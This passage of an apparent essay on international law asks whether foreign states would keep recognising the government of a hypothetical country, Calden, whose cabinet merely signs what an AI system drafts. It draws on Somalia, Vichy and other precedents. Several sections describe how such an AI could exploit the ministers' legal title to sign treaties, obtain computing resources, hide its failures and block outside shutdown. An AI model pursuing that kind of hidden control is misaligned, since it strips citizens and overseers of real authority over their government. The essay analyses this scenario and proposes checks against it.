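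If she and her whole cabinet resigned and nobody replaced them, Calden would legally be in the same position as Somalia in 1992, a state with no government, although its public services would still work. The AI system could not fill the vacancy, since Pavlopoulos describes a government as one or more persons who claim to govern. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) suggests that if a state gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, other states would probably recognize that status. But companies also have legal personality, and it does not qualify them to govern. Parliament would more likely elect new ministers, who would face the same problem as the old ones.

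### Why recognition would probably continue

Other states would keep recognizing Calden's government mainly because nobody else would be claiming to be the government. Calden's foreign minister really did sign its delegates' credentials, so the UN's Credentials Committee would have nothing to decide unless a rival or another member objected. Even if one did, deferring the decision would keep the sitting ambassador in place.

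Foreign ministries would also be reluctant to ask how Calden's cabinet makes decisions. Most share some of Mexico's old objection to judging other countries' internal affairs, and a government that questioned Calden's reliance on AI would invite questions about its own. American federal agencies, for example, reported about 1,200 existing or possible uses of AI in 2022, according to Srivastava and Bullock. African governments with restless regions had a similar reason not to encourage separatists in neighboring countries.

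Other states would also need someone who could sign agreements for Calden. It has bondholders, airlines that fly there and neighbors that share its rivers. If their governments stopped recognizing the cabinet, no one would have the authority to renew an air treaty or reschedule a loan. The $2 million in Somali rice money sat in a London court because nobody could give a valid receipt for it, and Calden and its trading partners would each have far more at stake.

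Pavlopoulos also argues that if a government had to respect human rights to count as a government, a state might escape responsibility for abuses, because the abusers would no longer be its government. Similarly, Calden could answer a claim for damages by saying that it had no government when the harm occurred. Continued recognition at least keeps someone answerable. International law has a fallback for people who exercise public authority when the official authorities are absent, but it was written with humans in mind and may not cover an AI.

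This is a good reason to hold the Caldenese state responsible, but a weaker reason to accept every new promise from its ministers, because they may be unable to keep any.

### What could make other states refuse

States have refused before to accept officials who only appeared to govern. Most refused to recognize Manchukuo, which Japan set up in northeast China in 1932, and the "Free Provisional Government" that Iraq installed in Kuwait in 1990. These refusals show that having local officials formally approve decisions is not always enough to win recognition. But in both cases a foreign army had invaded, and China and Kuwait's exiled government still claimed the territory, so other states could support them instead of the puppet government. Calden has not been invaded, and other states have no alternative government to support.

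The Vichy government in France is a better precedent for refusing recognition because it had a constitutional claim. In July 1940 the French parliament gave Marshal Philippe Pétain the power to write a new constitution. Many states accepted his government, although Germany occupied much of the country. Canada did so until Vichy ordered French forces to resist Allied troops. Canada then announced that the men in "nominal control" of France had no effective independence and ran only a German puppet government.

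By then Germany had dominated Vichy for more than two years. Canada presumably knew this, so the fighting seems to have changed its policy at least as much as any new evidence about who gave the orders. If other states treated Calden similarly, they would tolerate its dependence on AI until the system did something dangerous, such as attacking a neighbor's power grid, and only then accept the legal argument about autonomy.

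Danger alone is a poor reason to withdraw recognition, though. States can close an embassy, stop lending, impose sanctions or refuse to sign a treaty while still recognizing a cabinet as the government. A neighboring state that feared the system might prefer to keep recognizing Calden's ministers, because only they could lawfully invite foreign engineers to shut it down.

States are much more likely to refuse recognition if the government is dangerous, the AI's control is publicly proven, and they have someone else to recognize. Suppose Calden's system launched the attack, the prime minister said on television that she had tried to stop it, and the speaker of parliament then formed a rival cabinet abroad. If the prime minister went back to signing, many states might switch to the speaker. Without the speaker, they would probably stay with her, since withdrawing recognition would leave them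 with no one to talk to.

### How far Somalia is a precedent

People who cite Somalia usually mean that it was still recognized as a state after its government disappeared. The comparison works for statehood. Somalia remained a state without ministers, courts or police, so Calden, which has all three, can certainly remain one even with software writing its budget.

But Somalia is weak support for the claim that Calden's government would keep its recognition, and the 1990s are evidence against it. Barre's government soon lost recognition, and the interim government never won general acceptance. For most of that decade, Somalia had no cabinet that was still recognized after it had stopped governing, as a precedent for Calden's cabinet would require.

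The facts are also nearly opposite. Nobody governed Somalia, and anyone who visited Mogadishu in 1992 could see that the government was gone. Something governs Calden efficiently, and a visitor who saw its clean streets and weekly cabinet meetings could easily miss that the cabinet is not in control.

The measures outsiders usually check for signs of trouble might even improve. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and higher tax revenues. A foreign ministry that judged governments by such figures would rate Calden highly. If Niu is right that capable administrations can hide their failures, the system's mistakes might not reach foreign newspapers. Observers abroad also can't tell whether a cabinet signs good drafts because it agrees with them or because it must.

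Because Somalia's collapse was obvious, other states held conferences, sent troops and tried to build a new government. They would have no occasion to do this for Calden, where the loss of control would not be visible. Other states also lost little by withholding recognition from Somali factions that could deliver almost nothing. They would lose much more by cutting off a country with working ports and a good credit rating.

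After 2012, other states recognized a Somali federal government that depended on foreign troops and donors, and so hardly controlled its territory "of itself". They did so because they wanted Somalia to have a government and this was the best candidate. This suggests that states apply the requirement of independent control mainly to governments they already oppose, like the one in Phnom Penh in 1979. It is perhaps the best evidence Somalia offers that other states would keep recognizing Calden's ministers, although the comparison is limited because foreign troops and donors could not dictate everything the Somali government decided.

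Somalia shows that legal title can outlast the facts that once justified it. It is much less useful for judging who would hold the title when the administration still works and only the ministers have lost their power. Vichy and Noriega's Panama are closer comparisons for that case, though in both a human gave the orders.

### What a system could obtain through the ministers' title

An AI system in Calden has no legal standing of its own, so it can't own a building, borrow money or sign a treaty. But the ministers can turn its drafts into UN votes, loans that Calden's taxpayers must repay, fishing licenses and orders to the army. Other states recognize the ministers' signatures, so Calden could rent data centers abroad, import computer chips and give the system control of a new power station. The ministers would not need to know what these arrangements were for.

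Treaties may matter most because they outlast cabinets. *Large Language Models and International Law* has already tested language models on drafting treaties, from an extradition agreement between the United States and China to a ban on AI in nuclear command systems. If Calden's system drafted a treaty about AI and a minister with the proper credentials signed it, Calden would be bound, just as Somalia was bound by a memorandum that a Norwegian diplomat had drafted. The law of treaties lets a state escape a treaty that another party obtained by fraud or bribery, but not one that its minister signed because her own staff misled her.

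Some governments might regard such a system as a good treaty partner. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents built to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. If other states could check that Calden's system was built this way, they might trust Calden to keep a treaty more than they would trust a country whose next election could bring in a government that ignores it. But the article mostly sets aside the use of AI to negotiate or write treaties, and a treaty may not restrain a system much if that system wrote it.

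The title's most valuable benefit is protection from outsiders. Other states may not send people into Calden to switch off the servers unless its government consents, the Security Council authorizes it or they are acting in self-defense. Consent has to come from the cabinet, which signs what the system drafts. The right against such intervention kept weak African states safe from their neighbors, and here it would in effect protect the system from everyone except Calden's own citizens. The Council can still act against a threat to peace, whoever the government is, but any permanent member could veto that, including one that does profitable business with Calden.

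Even if the system had no ambitions, a badly specified goal, such as cutting the cost of electricity regardless of the consequences, could affect other countries just as easily through Calden's contracts and treaties.

### What could make other states look again

Outsiders could count how often Calden's ministers change a draft. Signing 4,000 documents in a row without an edit would look bad but would not prove much, since satisfied ministers would do the same. A disagreement would be better evidence. If a cabinet publicly ordered something and the administration refused, or acted only after the ministers gave in, outsiders would learn who was in charge. Calden's rejected budget was evidence of this kind, but foreign diplomats probably took the missing pensions for a computer fault.

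Other states could tell more easily whether an AI system controls a government if they had Niu's proposed lists of what the system left out, and logs of what happened when officials objected. Governments would have little reason to give such logs to foreigners, but a parliamentary inquiry or a leak might make them public. A minister's testimony would count for more if she gave it abroad, without the system's briefing notes. A written assurance from Calden that its ministers were in full control would be worthless, because the system would have drafted it.

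Institutions inside Calden could do more than foreigners to make other governments address the question of recognition. Pavlopoulos suggests that a claim to be the constitutional government becomes more doubtful when other central institutions of the same state contest it. Calden's supreme court might rule that the constitution requires ministers to make decisions themselves, or parliament might vote the cabinet out and send its own delegates to New York. If parliament did so, the Credentials Committee would have two competing sets of credentials to consider. It would probably defer a decision, but other governments would have to discuss the matter. The proposed open General Assembly resolutions on disputed governments would give them another place to do so.

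Other states could also ask for proof, before any crisis, that a government's ministers can still take decisions back from AI, which is what matters. A treaty on military AI, for example, might require each party to show inspectors every year that its ministers could suspend their AI systems and run essential services without them for a week. Nobody would have to judge how the government normally works.

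Powerful countries would probably resist such drills. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that intrusive inspections can expose a state's secrets, which is one reason agreements on advanced AI may be hard to reach. A government could also prepare for the announced week and remain helpless for the rest of the year. Still, a surprise drill would be hard to fake, and a country that refused even an announced one would give its treaty partners reason to worry.

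If Calden failed the drill, other governments would probably respond with measures much milder than derecognition. They might refuse new loans, delay treaties or insist on meeting ministers face to face, and they might offer to help train officials to write a budget again. The training would require the cabinet's agreement, so they would have to keep treating the cabinet as the government.
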